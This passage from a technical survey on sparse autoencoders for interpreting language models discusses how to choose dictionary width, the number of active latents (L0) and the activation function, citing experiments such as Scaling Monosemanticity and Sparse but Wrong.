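*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) extends this argument to the limiting case, where the dictionary is so wide that one of the best solutions has a separate latent for every data point. Fewer latents are enough if several data points lie in the same direction from the decoder bias, or if some are so close to the bias that they need no latent.

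Dorrell also derives a condition for when new latents stop helping. Suppose a data point's reconstruction error has length e. A new latent that points along this error, with a small activation a, lowers the squared error by about 2ae and raises the L1 penalty by λa, so it helps only if e is greater than λ/2. Once no data point has an error larger than this, further latents cannot reduce the loss. The width at which splitting stops therefore depends on both the penalty and the model. The analysis assumes an ideal encoder, so the simple encoder of an ordinary SAE may behave differently.

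*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives experimental support for the role of the penalty. Its toy network has 64 hidden neurons and a task that limits how many features could be meaningful. As the dictionary grew from half to 16 times the size of the hidden layer, the estimated number of features levelled off if the L1 coefficient was at least 0.1, but kept growing if it was 0.01. A coefficient of 10 suppressed the features entirely.

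Extra latents can also split a feature that occupies more than one dimension, such as the circles for days and months mentioned earlier. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from a circle. Each latent covered an arc, and adding latents shortened the arcs and lowered the loss slightly. An SAE trained on a real model might use many latents this way instead of learning rarer features.

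### Missing concepts and dead latents

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs of three widths on Claude 3 Sonnet.

| Latents | Dead | Alive (approximate) | Latents for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. The same SAE had eleven latents for San Francisco, so it was too large to represent that city with a single latent, even though it was too small to cover all the boroughs.

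Whether a concept had a latent depended largely on how common it was. Templeton and colleagues searched for latents representing chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, testing 100 to 200 concepts of each kind. A concept had about an even chance of having a latent when its frequency in the training text was slightly below 1 divided by the number of alive latents. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs an SAE with about a billion alive latents to have an even chance.

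This is a useful rough guide, but it comes from three SAEs for one model and from concepts with unambiguous one-word names. The reconstruction can also include a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

A high share of dead latents doesn't prove that an SAE has run out of features to learn. In the largest SAE above, nearly two thirds of the latents were dead, yet many boroughs had no latent. The share of dead latents also depends heavily on training methods. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures, but only 7% were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents trained with them.

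*ELROND* (2026) reports a sweep on a much smaller dataset, 50,000 gradients from an image-generating model, with 32 active latents per input. As the width rose from 2,048 to 65,536, the share of latents that ever fired fell from 73% to 14%. The researchers chose the narrowest SAE because it used the largest share of its latents. But the number of latents that fired grew from 1,497 to 9,228, rising by 40 to 50% with each doubling of width without levelling off, so the counts don't show that the narrowest SAE had found every useful direction.

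### Scaling to 16 million latents

In 2024, much larger SAEs seemed the natural way to find the missing concepts. Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-latent SAE on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, and fitted a formula for how reconstruction error depends on width and on the number of active latents. With 32 active latents, their formula works out at roughly

error = 0.20 + 1.5 × n^(−0.16)

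where n is the width and an error of 1 means doing no better than always predicting the average activation. This gives an error of 0.36 for one million latents and 0.30 for 16 million. Each doubling removes about a tenth of the error above 0.20, and no width brings it below that level.

Gao and colleagues warned that lower reconstruction error in a wider SAE doesn't show that its latents are better. With more latents to choose from, the same number of active latents can carry more information. An infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every input perfectly by giving each its own latent, yet reveal no structure.

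They therefore also tested how well the language model worked with the SAE's reconstruction in place of its own activations, and whether single latents could predict the labels in 61 classification datasets. Two further tests checked whether simple token patterns could describe when a latent fires, and whether ablating a latent affected only a few output tokens. Wider SAEs generally did better on these measures. Still, replacing GPT-4's activations with the largest SAE's reconstruction raised its loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. The researchers also judged that many of the latents' activations, especially for GPT-4, were not yet monosemantic enough.

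### Whether a right size exists

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an SAE of unlimited width would return an ideal set of "true features", and that a narrower SAE would summarize that set with less specific features. If so, the exact width would matter less than it seems.

Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, introduced a way to compare SAEs that bears on this conjecture. They add a latent from a wide SAE to a narrow one and measure the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the narrow SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the narrow SAE already had this information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. They call this kind a reconstruction latent, and it should replace its counterparts in the narrow SAE instead of being added alongside them.

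Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, applied this method to eight GPT-2 Small SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents and two Gemma 2 2B SAEs. Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so they used cosine similarity as a shortcut. In GPT-2, they classed a latent as novel if its similarity to every decoder column in the narrower SAE was below 0.7.

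Of the 1,536 latents in their second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". The smallest SAE's error was 0.59 higher on inputs where this latent fired than on other inputs, while the difference was 0.29 for the SAE that had the latent. The researchers could move step by step from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding novel latents and swapping in reconstruction latents. Both kinds of change lowered the error on average. The workshop abstract *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes* reports the same two categories for GPT-2 and Pythia-410M.

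Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the narrower SAE, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square". To investigate, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder columns of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four to reconstruct each column. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts including scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-SAE's latents also resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar width.

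Leask and colleagues conclude that narrower SAEs are incomplete and that the latents of wider ones are often not basic units. The evidence for incompleteness is stronger, since adding novel latents directly lowers the error. The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder columns, and the rest may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Their experiments stopped far short of the largest SAEs, but the results show no sign that the latents were settling into a final set.

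A commenter on Bussmann and Leask's post hoped that a concept with seven exclusive alternatives would split into seven latents and stay at seven in wider SAEs. By Dorrell's argument, this should happen only if the inputs within each alternative are nearly identical, or if the penalty is strong enough to outweigh the benefit of representing their differences. Otherwise, splitting can continue even if the model has a definite set of features. Failure to converge is therefore evidence against SAEs as a way to find such a set, but not evidence that the set doesn't exist. Leask and colleagues remain uncertain whether it does.

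They advise trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. Bricken and colleagues had similarly suggested using a narrow SAE to find broad categories of behaviour and a wider one to study the details. Researchers have chosen very different sizes. *ELROND* used as many latents as input dimensions, while *Med-SegLens* (Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli, 2026) used 16 times as many for models that outline brain tumours in scans, because narrower SAEs gave broader and less interpretable latents.

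The best width can also depend on the model. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, trained four language models on facts about invented authors, then tried to make each model forget one author by damping the latents most specific to that author. Selectivity is the rise in loss on that author's facts divided by the rise on facts the model should keep.

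| Latents | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| 16,384 | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| 65,536 | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

Greater width clearly helped in the two largest models and slightly hurt in the smallest. Hatua and colleagues link this to the overlap between the latents active for the author to forget and those active for the authors to keep. The overlap stayed near 0.96 in GPT-2 Small and fell in the other models. But the link is loose, because the overlap fell most in Llama, from 0.94 to 0.33, while selectivity rose most in GPT-2 Large, where the overlap fell only from 0.90 to 0.80. The researchers also fixed the L1 coefficient rather than L0, so some of the differences may come from a change in sparsity.

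### Running a width sweep

The procedure below combines lessons from these studies, none of which tested it as a whole.

The choice of dictionary size can start from the rarest concept that needs its own latent. If that concept occurs once in 100,000 tokens, the rule from Templeton and colleagues gives an estimate of about 100,000 alive latents. A reasonable sweep includes SAEs narrower and wider than this, each four times as wide as the last, with at least three seeds per width.

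A comparison of dictionary sizes should use the same language model, layer, training text and SAE design throughout. It should also hold L0, the average number of latents active per token, constant by setting k directly or adjusting the sparsity penalty λ. A fixed λ doesn't guarantee a constant L0. In the GPT-2 SAEs of Leask and colleagues, which all used the same penalty, L0 rose from 35 at 768 latents to 42 at 3,072. The value of L0 is a separate choice, and one that is too low can itself cause latents to mix features.

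The learning rate and the amount of training should change with width. Gao and colleagues found that the highest usable learning rate is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the width, so it halves when the width quadruples. The number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as n^0.6, which is about 2.3 times as many tokens for each quadrupling. If SAEs of every width get the same training, the widest may look worse only because they haven't converged.

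Then plot several quantities against width:

| Quantity | Sign of too few latents | Sign of too many latents |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the intended task | still rising | flat or falling |
| Coverage of a fixed list of concepts, from common to rare | needed concepts have no latent | no further concepts appear |
| Latents per familiar concept | one latent covers several concepts | many latents share one concept |
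| Novel latents compared with the next narrower SAE | many, and they lower the error | few |
| Number of alive latents | rises almost as fast as the width | stops rising despite measures against dead latents |

Use counts as well as percentages for latents that pass some test. A percentage can fall merely because the dictionary has grown.

Reconstruction error is worth plotting to check training, but it won't show when to stop enlarging the dictionary. In the GPT-2 SAEs, it fell from 2.72 at 768 latents to 1.89, 1.46 and then 1.21 as the number of latents quadrupled each time, and no width stood out.

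It is reasonable to stop widening the SAE when two successive quadruplings improve the task score by less than the difference between seeds. The best choice is then the narrowest SAE whose score is within that difference of the highest score. If the score is still rising at the widest SAE that is practical to train, that width is a lower bound. A final check is to add a few dozen latents to the chosen SAE and continue training it alongside a copy without them. If the latents that matter for the task shift towards the new ones, they were probably still hedging, and a wider SAE is worth trying.

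## Choosing how many latents may be active

L0 is the average number of latents active per input. A higher L0 lowers the reconstruction error but leaves more latents to interpret for each input. Researchers usually plot error against L0 and pick a point on the curve. They also use such plots to compare SAE designs, judging the design with lower error at a given L0 to be better. Karvonen and colleagues report that this comparison has dominated SAE development, though they consider a good curve necessary but not sufficient.

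In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) object to both uses of the plot. They argue that an SAE has a correct L0 and that its latents mix features if L0 is lower or higher. They also argue that when L0 is too low, the plot favours the wrong SAE.

### Five features, then fifty

Their smallest experiment has five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions and an SAE with five latents, enough for one per feature. Each feature is present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. The SAE uses BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents across a batch of inputs, so its L0 can be a fraction.

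With an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five features perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started an SAE at this correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, and it moved away. The latents for features 1 to 4 each mixed in some of feature 0 but none of the other three features. When the correlation was negative, they mixed in a negative amount of feature 0, and when there was no correlation, they didn't mix. The mixing grew as L0 fell from 2 to 1.7, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features. Since the SAE started at the correct solution, the result can't be explained by training failing to find it.

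This is a form of feature hedging, caused by too few active latents rather than too few latents in total. The negative case may be a bigger problem for language models, since most pairs of concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter".

The larger experiment has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. The SAEs have 50 latents.

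| L0 of the SAE | Latents after training |
|---|---|
| 5 | all mix features, especially those for common features |
| 11 | each matches one feature |
| 18 | some mix features, but many are still correct |

Mixing at an L0 of 18 has a different cause. An SAE allowed to use more latents than there are active features can reconstruct its input well with many different sets of directions, so minimizing reconstruction error does little to select the correct set.

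### Why the correct dictionary has a worse error

To find out why training moves away from the correct dictionary, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE from the true feature directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the same L0, whose latents were all mixtures of features.

A rough calculation accounts for the 4.88. About 11 features are active on an average input and the SAE can represent 5, so it leaves out about 6. The features are perpendicular, so each missing one adds its squared strength to the error. Strengths vary around 1 and the SAE drops the weakest features, which contribute about 0.8 each, or 4.8 in total. The trained SAE reduces this error by mixing into each latent some of the features that tend to be active with it. When the latent fires, the reconstruction then includes a little of the features that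 would otherwise be left out.

The paper also proves that when L0 is low, mixing features in a latent reduces the squared error. In the table's example, features i and j are perpendicular, and latent i tilts slightly towards feature j, so that its direction becomes proportional to wᵢ + 0.1wⱼ. The table gives the squared error in the plane of the two features on inputs where latent i fires, with every active feature at strength 1.

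| Feature j | Error before the tilt | Error after the tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Present, but the L0 limit excludes its latent | 1 | 0.80 |
| Present, and its latent fires too | 0 | 0.02 |
| Absent | 0 | 0.01 |

For small tilts, the gain in the top row is proportional to the tilt, while the losses in the other rows are proportional to its square. So a small enough tilt lowers the average error, no matter how rarely the limit excludes feature j. The theorem covers any number of features and implies that the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error. Training will move away from the correct dictionary whenever some inputs have more active features than the SAE is allowed to use.

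The proof assumes an SAE with tied encoder and decoder weights and no biases. In that SAE, mixing features lowers the loss if they ever co-occur, so uncorrelated features should mix too, and the mixing should always be positive. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments found no mixing without correlation, and negative mixing with negative correlation. They attribute the sign of the mixing to the correlation, but the gain in their proof depends on the product of two positive strengths, which can't change sign. The decoder bias probably explains the difference. It can supply the average amount of every missing feature, so including another feature in a latent helps only if that feature is more or less common than usual when the latent fires, as in the least-squares example for narrow SAEs. The experiments therefore support only the narrower claim that a low L0 mixes correlated features.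 This is still a problem in language models, where few features are independent.

The same experiment undermines the plots of error against L0. At every L0 below 11, the trained SAE had a lower error than the SAE built from the true features, even at an L0 of 1, where its latents bore almost no relation to those features. A researcher who relied on such a plot at these L0 values would reject a training method that found the correct dictionary. At an L0 of 11 the problem disappears, because training finds the correct dictionary. Reconstruction error can still be informative, but a comparison at a low L0 may favor the design that is best at mixing features. Real SAEs show a similar conflict. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct the input from smaller subsets of their latents, did slightly worse on reconstruction than other designs but much better at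 separating concepts.

### Starting too high or too low

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also changed L0 during training, using the model with 50 features. They started one SAE at an L0 of 20 and another at 2, moved both L0s steadily to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps, and trained the SAEs for 5,000 more. The SAE that started too high learned the correct features, but the one that started too low still had many wrong latents at the end.

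Their explanation is that mixed latents give a lower error when L0 is too low, which pushes training into a local minimum that is hard to leave. There is no comparable pressure when L0 is too high. The test was short, and longer training at the correct L0 might have repaired more of the latents. Still, when changing L0 during training, it is better to start above the target and lower it.

### Overlap between decoder columns

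In a language model nobody knows the true L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the SAE itself. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their decoder columns should overlap. The decoder pairwise cosine similarity is the average size of this overlap,

c = sum of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of latents / number of pairs

where dᵢ is the decoder column of latent i. An SAE with n latents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose two latents represent perpendicular features, but each also contains 0.3 of a third feature. Their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Taking the absolute value ensures that positive and negative mixing don't cancel out.

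In the model with 50 features, c was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The minimum stayed near 11 when the researchers squeezed the features into 40 dimensions, which made their true directions overlap. With only 25 latents, the minimum moved to about 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. A narrower SAE therefore needs a lower L0, so the width should be chosen first.

A low c doesn't prove that latents are monosemantic. The two rotated neurons described at the beginning both respond to both features, yet their directions are perpendicular. Random directions score well too. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, their average overlap is only about 0.017. The measure is useful for comparing SAEs that differ only in L0, and a sweep could go as follows:

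1. Fix the model, layer, training text, SAE design and width.
2. Train SAEs at widely spaced values of L0, such as 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800, with about three seeds each. Karvonen and colleagues advise a range of 20 to 200 for comparing designs, but that may stop too early for this purpose.
3. Compute c for each SAE. The published code includes all latents. It is sensible to repeat the calculation without dead latents, since their number may change with L0.
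4. Plot c against L0 and read the curve from right to left. Look for the elbow, the point just before c rises sharply as L0 becomes too low.
5. Train more SAEs around the elbow and choose between them with a test of the intended use, or with sparse probing if labelled data exist.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to automate the search by adjusting L0 during training to minimise c. This worked very well on toy data, but it required a lot of tuning on language models. The curve is shallow near the correct L0, and c responds to a change in L0 only after many steps, so the method easily overshoots.

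### Results on Gemma and Llama

They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They compared c with performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks.

| Model and layer | Shape of the curve for c | Best sparse probing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, layer 7 | clear minimum, elbow near 200 | near 200 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 5 | sharp rise below about 200, long shallow stretch above | near 200 |

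They also compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The value of c was lowest at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. Both did poorly on sparse probing at very low L0, but JumpReLU did much better than BatchTopK at high L0.

JumpReLU's behaviour on toy data may explain this. The designer of a JumpReLU SAE sets a sparsity coefficient, and training determines L0. In the model with 50 features, L0 stayed near the correct value of 11 over a wide range of coefficients, instead of falling steadily as the coefficient rose, as one would expect. A plateau like this could be another clue to the right L0, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed it only on toy data and with one JumpReLU training recipe.

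Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that L0 values below 100 were very common among the SAEs on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE latents, and they conclude that most SAEs in use have too low an L0. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond their evidence, which comes from a few layers of two small models. Their own argument also implies that a narrower SAE should have a lower L0, and the published SAEs vary in width.

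### Is there one correct value?

On toy data, c is lowest at the correct L0. On layer 5 of Gemma, the minimum lies somewhere in the shallow stretch, but the best probing results occur at the elbow. Choosing the elbow is therefore partly a rule fitted to the probing results, and the elbow has to be located by eye. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some minima are broad, and they recommend c mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly wrong, especially those that are too low.

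*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested common measures of SAE quality and found this large set of probing tasks the most reliable. Scoring the same SAE again changed the result by only about 0.2%. But when the paper compared four similar SAEs, using 16 latents per probe as in the layer 12 experiment, a different one scored highest with each of three training seeds. So a clear drop in probing performance at low L0 is believable, but the exact position of the peak is much less certain.

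*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) also found that SAEs with a higher L0 gave better sparse probes on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, while width hardly mattered. This fits the claim that many SAEs are too sparse. The result could also arise because more active latents give a probe more information, but that would not easily explain why BatchTopK's scores fall at very high L0.

A single L0 may not suit all latents in the same SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected activations from layer 12 of Gemma onto the decoder columns. A column that contains parts of many features should overlap somewhat with almost any input, which would spread the projections widely around zero. The spread was wide at L0s of 10 and 2,000 and narrow at 200. It was even narrower at 750, but a large group of strong positive projections also appeared. They suspect that at 750 some latents had become cleaner while others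 had begun to mix features, which would mean the same L0 can be too low for some latents and too high for others. They couldn't check this because the model's true features aren't known. If they are right, this would favour JumpReLU, whose thresholds can differ between latents.

The toy model has a true L0 because the experimenter chose its features. In a language model, the number of active features depends on what counts as a feature. The word "Canada" might activate "country", "North America", "noun" and "starts with C", or a single feature for Canada that covers several of these. Widening an SAE can therefore raise the best L0 by adding latents for missing features, or lower it by adding a narrow latent that fires in place of two general ones. The correct L0 is better understood as a property of an SAE of a given width on a given layer and dataset than of the language model.

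A larger synthetic test supports the view that the best L0 depends on an SAE's width. On a benchmark with 16,384 features and a true L0 of 34, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an L0 of about 25 was a good setting for most SAEs with 4,096 latents. A higher L0 improved recall but reduced precision, so the best choice depends partly on which kind of error matters more.

The best L0 may also depend on the application. Steering means fixing a latent's activation at a chosen value to change what the model writes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that a low L0 explains many disappointing steering results, because steering with a mixed latent changes several features at once. The evidence so far is less clear. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared interpretability with steering in 90 SAEs, with L0 between about 50 and 820. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report in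 *Steering LLMs?* that the link between the two was strongest in JumpReLU SAEs with a low L0. In their own experiments, they could steer Gemma 2 with both low-L0 and high-L0 SAEs after using labelled text to choose the latents.

### Other ways to choose L0

Description length offers a different criterion, which researchers had already applied to older forms of sparse coding in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011). The idea is to prefer the model that describes the data in the fewest bits. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied it to SAEs. To transmit one activation vector, a sender has to state which latents are active and how strongly. With n latents and B bits of precision per activation, this takes at most about

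L0 × (B + log₂ n) bits

Lowering L0 shortens the message, but keeping the error the same then usually requires a larger n, which means each active latent takes more bits to name. The example uses GPT-2 activations with B = 7.

| Way of describing an activation vector | Active units | Units to choose from | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 768 raw values | 768 | not needed | 5,376 |
| A typical SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
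| One latent for every possible input | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | about 2,006 |

*Interpretability as Compression* gives 13,993 bits for the last row because it multiplies 7 by log₂ n instead of adding them. When they are added, the typical SAE still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin. The SAE also benefits from being allowed some error, while the other two descriptions are exact.

Unlike L0, description length can penalize needless feature splitting. Suppose two independent features are each present on 10% of inputs. Adding a third latent for their combination lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19, but raises the number of bits needed to specify which latents are active from 0.938 to 0.954. If the features occurred together often enough, the extra latent would shorten the description instead.

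To use the method, one chooses a tolerable error, trains SAEs of various widths and L0s that meet it, and rounds their activations as coarsely as the tolerance allows. One then calculates how many bits each SAE needs, based on how often its activations take each value, and picks the SAE that needs the fewest. Ayonrinde and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits. The SAE with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes. Sparser SAEs had latents that resembled whole digits, and denser ones had latents for small fragments.

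Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that this method can't choose L0 for a given width, because it compares only SAEs with nearly equal error, and changing L0 at a fixed width changes the error. It works better for choosing width and L0 together, or for comparing designs. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) used it to compare ordinary SAEs with a design that activates latents in small groups. At the same error, the grouped design needed fewer bits to describe activations from the image model DINOv3 at every width and sparsity level tested.

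*Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) introduces an SAE whose number of active latents varies with the input. If feature directions were exactly perpendicular, the squared length of an activation vector would equal the sum of its squared feature activations. The SAE activates just enough latents for this sum to match the squared length. It reconstructed activations better than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on two of the three GPT-2 layers tested.

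The theory behind this method gives little assurance about real SAEs. Its error bound is informative only if the largest overlap between any two directions is below 1/(n − 1), or about 0.00008 for the 12,288 latents used here. Even random directions in 768 dimensions overlap by 0.03 on average. The method also replaces k with the weight of an extra loss term that keeps the two lengths close. Lee and colleagues used a weight of 1/32, and other values gave worse results than TopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that its L0 seems to be far higher than most researchers would consider practical.

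One could also choose L0 after training. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) trained a single SAE to reconstruct its input at many values of L0 up to 128. This SAE reconstructed at least as well as SAEs trained separately for 32, 64 or 128 active latents. But all values of L0 share one dictionary, and training at the lowest values should favor mixed latents. Reconstruction error wouldn't measure this, so one would have to check the latents themselves, for example by comparing c for the shared dictionary with c for an SAE trained only at the highest L0.

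## Choosing the activation function and sparsity penalty

The activation function and the sparsity penalty together determine which latents fire and how strongly. The designer sets L0 directly with TopK, BatchTopK and matching pursuit. ReLU, Gated and JumpReLU SAEs are normally trained with a chosen penalty coefficient, and the designer sees the resulting L0 only after training, so reaching a particular L0 can take several attempts.

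### ReLU with an L1 penalty

A ReLU SAE keeps every positive score and relies on the L1 penalty to leave most latents at zero. But the penalty also reduces activations that should be large. Suppose a single latent has a decoder column of length one that points exactly along a feature, and the feature has strength x on some input. If the latent's activation is z, the loss is

(x − z)² + λz

The derivative with respect to z is −2(x − z) + λ, which is zero at

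z = x − λ/2

With an L1 penalty, the loss for a feature of strength x and activation a is (x − a)² + λa. This loss is lowest at a = x − λ/2, or at a = 0 if x is below λ/2. With x = 1 and λ = 0.2, the best activation is 0.9, which gives a loss of 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19, while the accurate value of 1 gives 0.20. L1 shrinks strong and weak activations by the same amount, here 0.1, so a feature of strength 0.2 loses half its activation.

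A larger λ removes more of the weak activations, many of which are interference, but it also shrinks the strong ones further. A fixed penalty of λ for each active latent would avoid this shrinkage. If a latent's accurate value is x, the loss would be λ when it activates at x and x² when it outputs zero. The latent should therefore activate whenever x is above √λ, and the penalty would not push its activation below x.

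| Feature strength | Best activation, L1 with λ = 0.2 | Best activation, L1 with λ = 0.9 | Best activation, fixed cost of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 1 |

An L1 penalty strong enough to keep the latent at zero for all feature strengths below 0.45 also removes almost half the activation of a feature at full strength.

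Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, measured shrinkage across a whole SAE with the ratio

γ = average of ‖ĥ‖² / average of (ĥ · h)

where h is the activation vector and ĥ its reconstruction. A ratio of 1 means no shrinkage, and the single latent above gives 0.81/0.9 = 0.9. In their ReLU SAEs the ratio was below 1 and fell as λ rose.

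### Gated SAEs

Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoid shrinkage by computing separately whether a latent is active and how large its activation is. For a latent with encoder row e, leaving out the decoder bias,

gate = e · h + b₁

size = ReLU(s(e · h) + b₂)

and the activation is equal to the size if the gate is positive, and zero otherwise. Both parts use the same direction e, so the design adds only two numbers per latent, the scale s and an extra bias.

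The L1 penalty applies to the positive part of the gate and not to the size, so it no longer lowers the activations that reach the decoder. But the switch from off to on has no useful gradient, so the loss includes a second reconstruction to train the gate to detect which features are present. It uses the positive gate values as activations, and its copy of the decoder is frozen so that these shrunken values cannot distort the decoder columns. Running the decoder twice adds about 50% to the computation in each training step. The designer still controls L0 only through λ.

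### TopK and BatchTopK

A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest scores and needs no sparsity penalty, so nothing pushes the active latents below their best values. Gao and colleagues adopted the method from Makhzani and Frey's 2013 work on autoencoders.

To check for shrinkage, they froze each SAE's decoder and its choice of active latents, then searched for the activation sizes that gave the best reconstruction. In ReLU SAEs, these sizes were larger on average than the encoder's own, as the calculation above predicts. In TopK SAEs, they were closer to the encoder's and showed no bias upwards or downwards.

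The drawback is that every token gets exactly k latents, though a comma probably needs fewer than a technical term. Gao and colleagues thought this restriction was probably suboptimal and suggested fixing only the average number of latents per token.

BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda proposed in 2024, lets the number of active latents vary between inputs by ranking activations across a batch. With 1,000 inputs and k = 50, it keeps the 50,000 largest activations in the batch. One input may use 10 latents and another 90, but the average is still 50. Whether a latent fires during training therefore depends partly on which other inputs are in the batch. After training, the usual method replaces the ranking with one fixed threshold, estimated from the training batches, so the average number of active latents on new text (L0) can differ from k.

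### JumpReLU

JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold θ. With a threshold of 0.45, a score of 0.3 becomes 0 and a score of 1 remains 1. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained such SAEs with the loss

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

This is the fixed cost in the last column of the table, so there is no shrinkage.

The thresholds are difficult to train. For almost any single input, moving θ slightly changes neither the reconstruction nor the number of active latents, so the gradient is zero. The average loss over many inputs does change, because some scores lie close to θ. Raising θ switches off the latents that are only just active, which lowers the penalty by λ for each one but removes its contribution to the reconstruction. θ should rise if those contributions reduce the error by less than λ on average, and fall if they reduce it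 by more.

Training estimates this balance from the scores in each batch that fall within a narrow window around θ. Too narrow a window makes the estimate noisy, and too wide a window biases it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues rescaled the activations to a standard size and found that a width of 0.001 worked across the models and layers they tried.

They also trained JumpReLU SAEs to a chosen L0 by replacing the penalty with λ(L0/target − 1)². A Gated SAE with shared directions computes the same function as a JumpReLU SAE, so the two differ only in how training finds the weights and thresholds.

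Penalising the number of active latents doesn't remove the incentive to combine concepts. In the earlier "blue square" example, using one combined latent instead of two lowers this penalty from 2λ to λ, a larger reduction than with L1.

### Matching pursuit

The encoders described so far score all the latents at once, using the original activation vector. This can make the wrong latents fire when decoder columns overlap. Suppose the columns for A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the encoder rows equal the decoder columns, and the input contains only A at strength 1. A scores 1 and B scores 0.8, so B may fire even though it is absent.

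Matching pursuit, an older algorithm for sparse coding, chooses latents one at a time:

1. Start with a remainder equal to the activation vector minus the decoder bias.
2. Take the dot product of every decoder column with the remainder, and choose the latent with the highest value.
3. Add that value to the latent's activation, and subtract the matching multiple of its column from the remainder.
4. Repeat for k steps, or until the remainder is small.

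In the example, the remainder is zero after the algorithm chooses A, so B never fires. The number of steps limits how many latents can be active, and there is no penalty to cause shrinkage.

The weakness of choosing latents one at a time is that each choice is final. If an input contains "blue" and "square" equally and the dictionary also has a latent for "blue square", the combined latent is chosen first because it scores 1.41, compared with 1 for each of the others. Orthogonal matching pursuit recalculates the activations of all chosen latents after every step, but it doesn't undo a bad choice.

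Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced the encoders of trained SAEs with a faster variant, gradient pursuit, but did not train SAEs with it. They point out that an iterative method is less convenient for tracing a model's computations than an encoder that makes each latent an explicit function of the input. They left open whether such methods would recover features that the language model cannot extract.

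### How much of the gain comes from removing shrinkage

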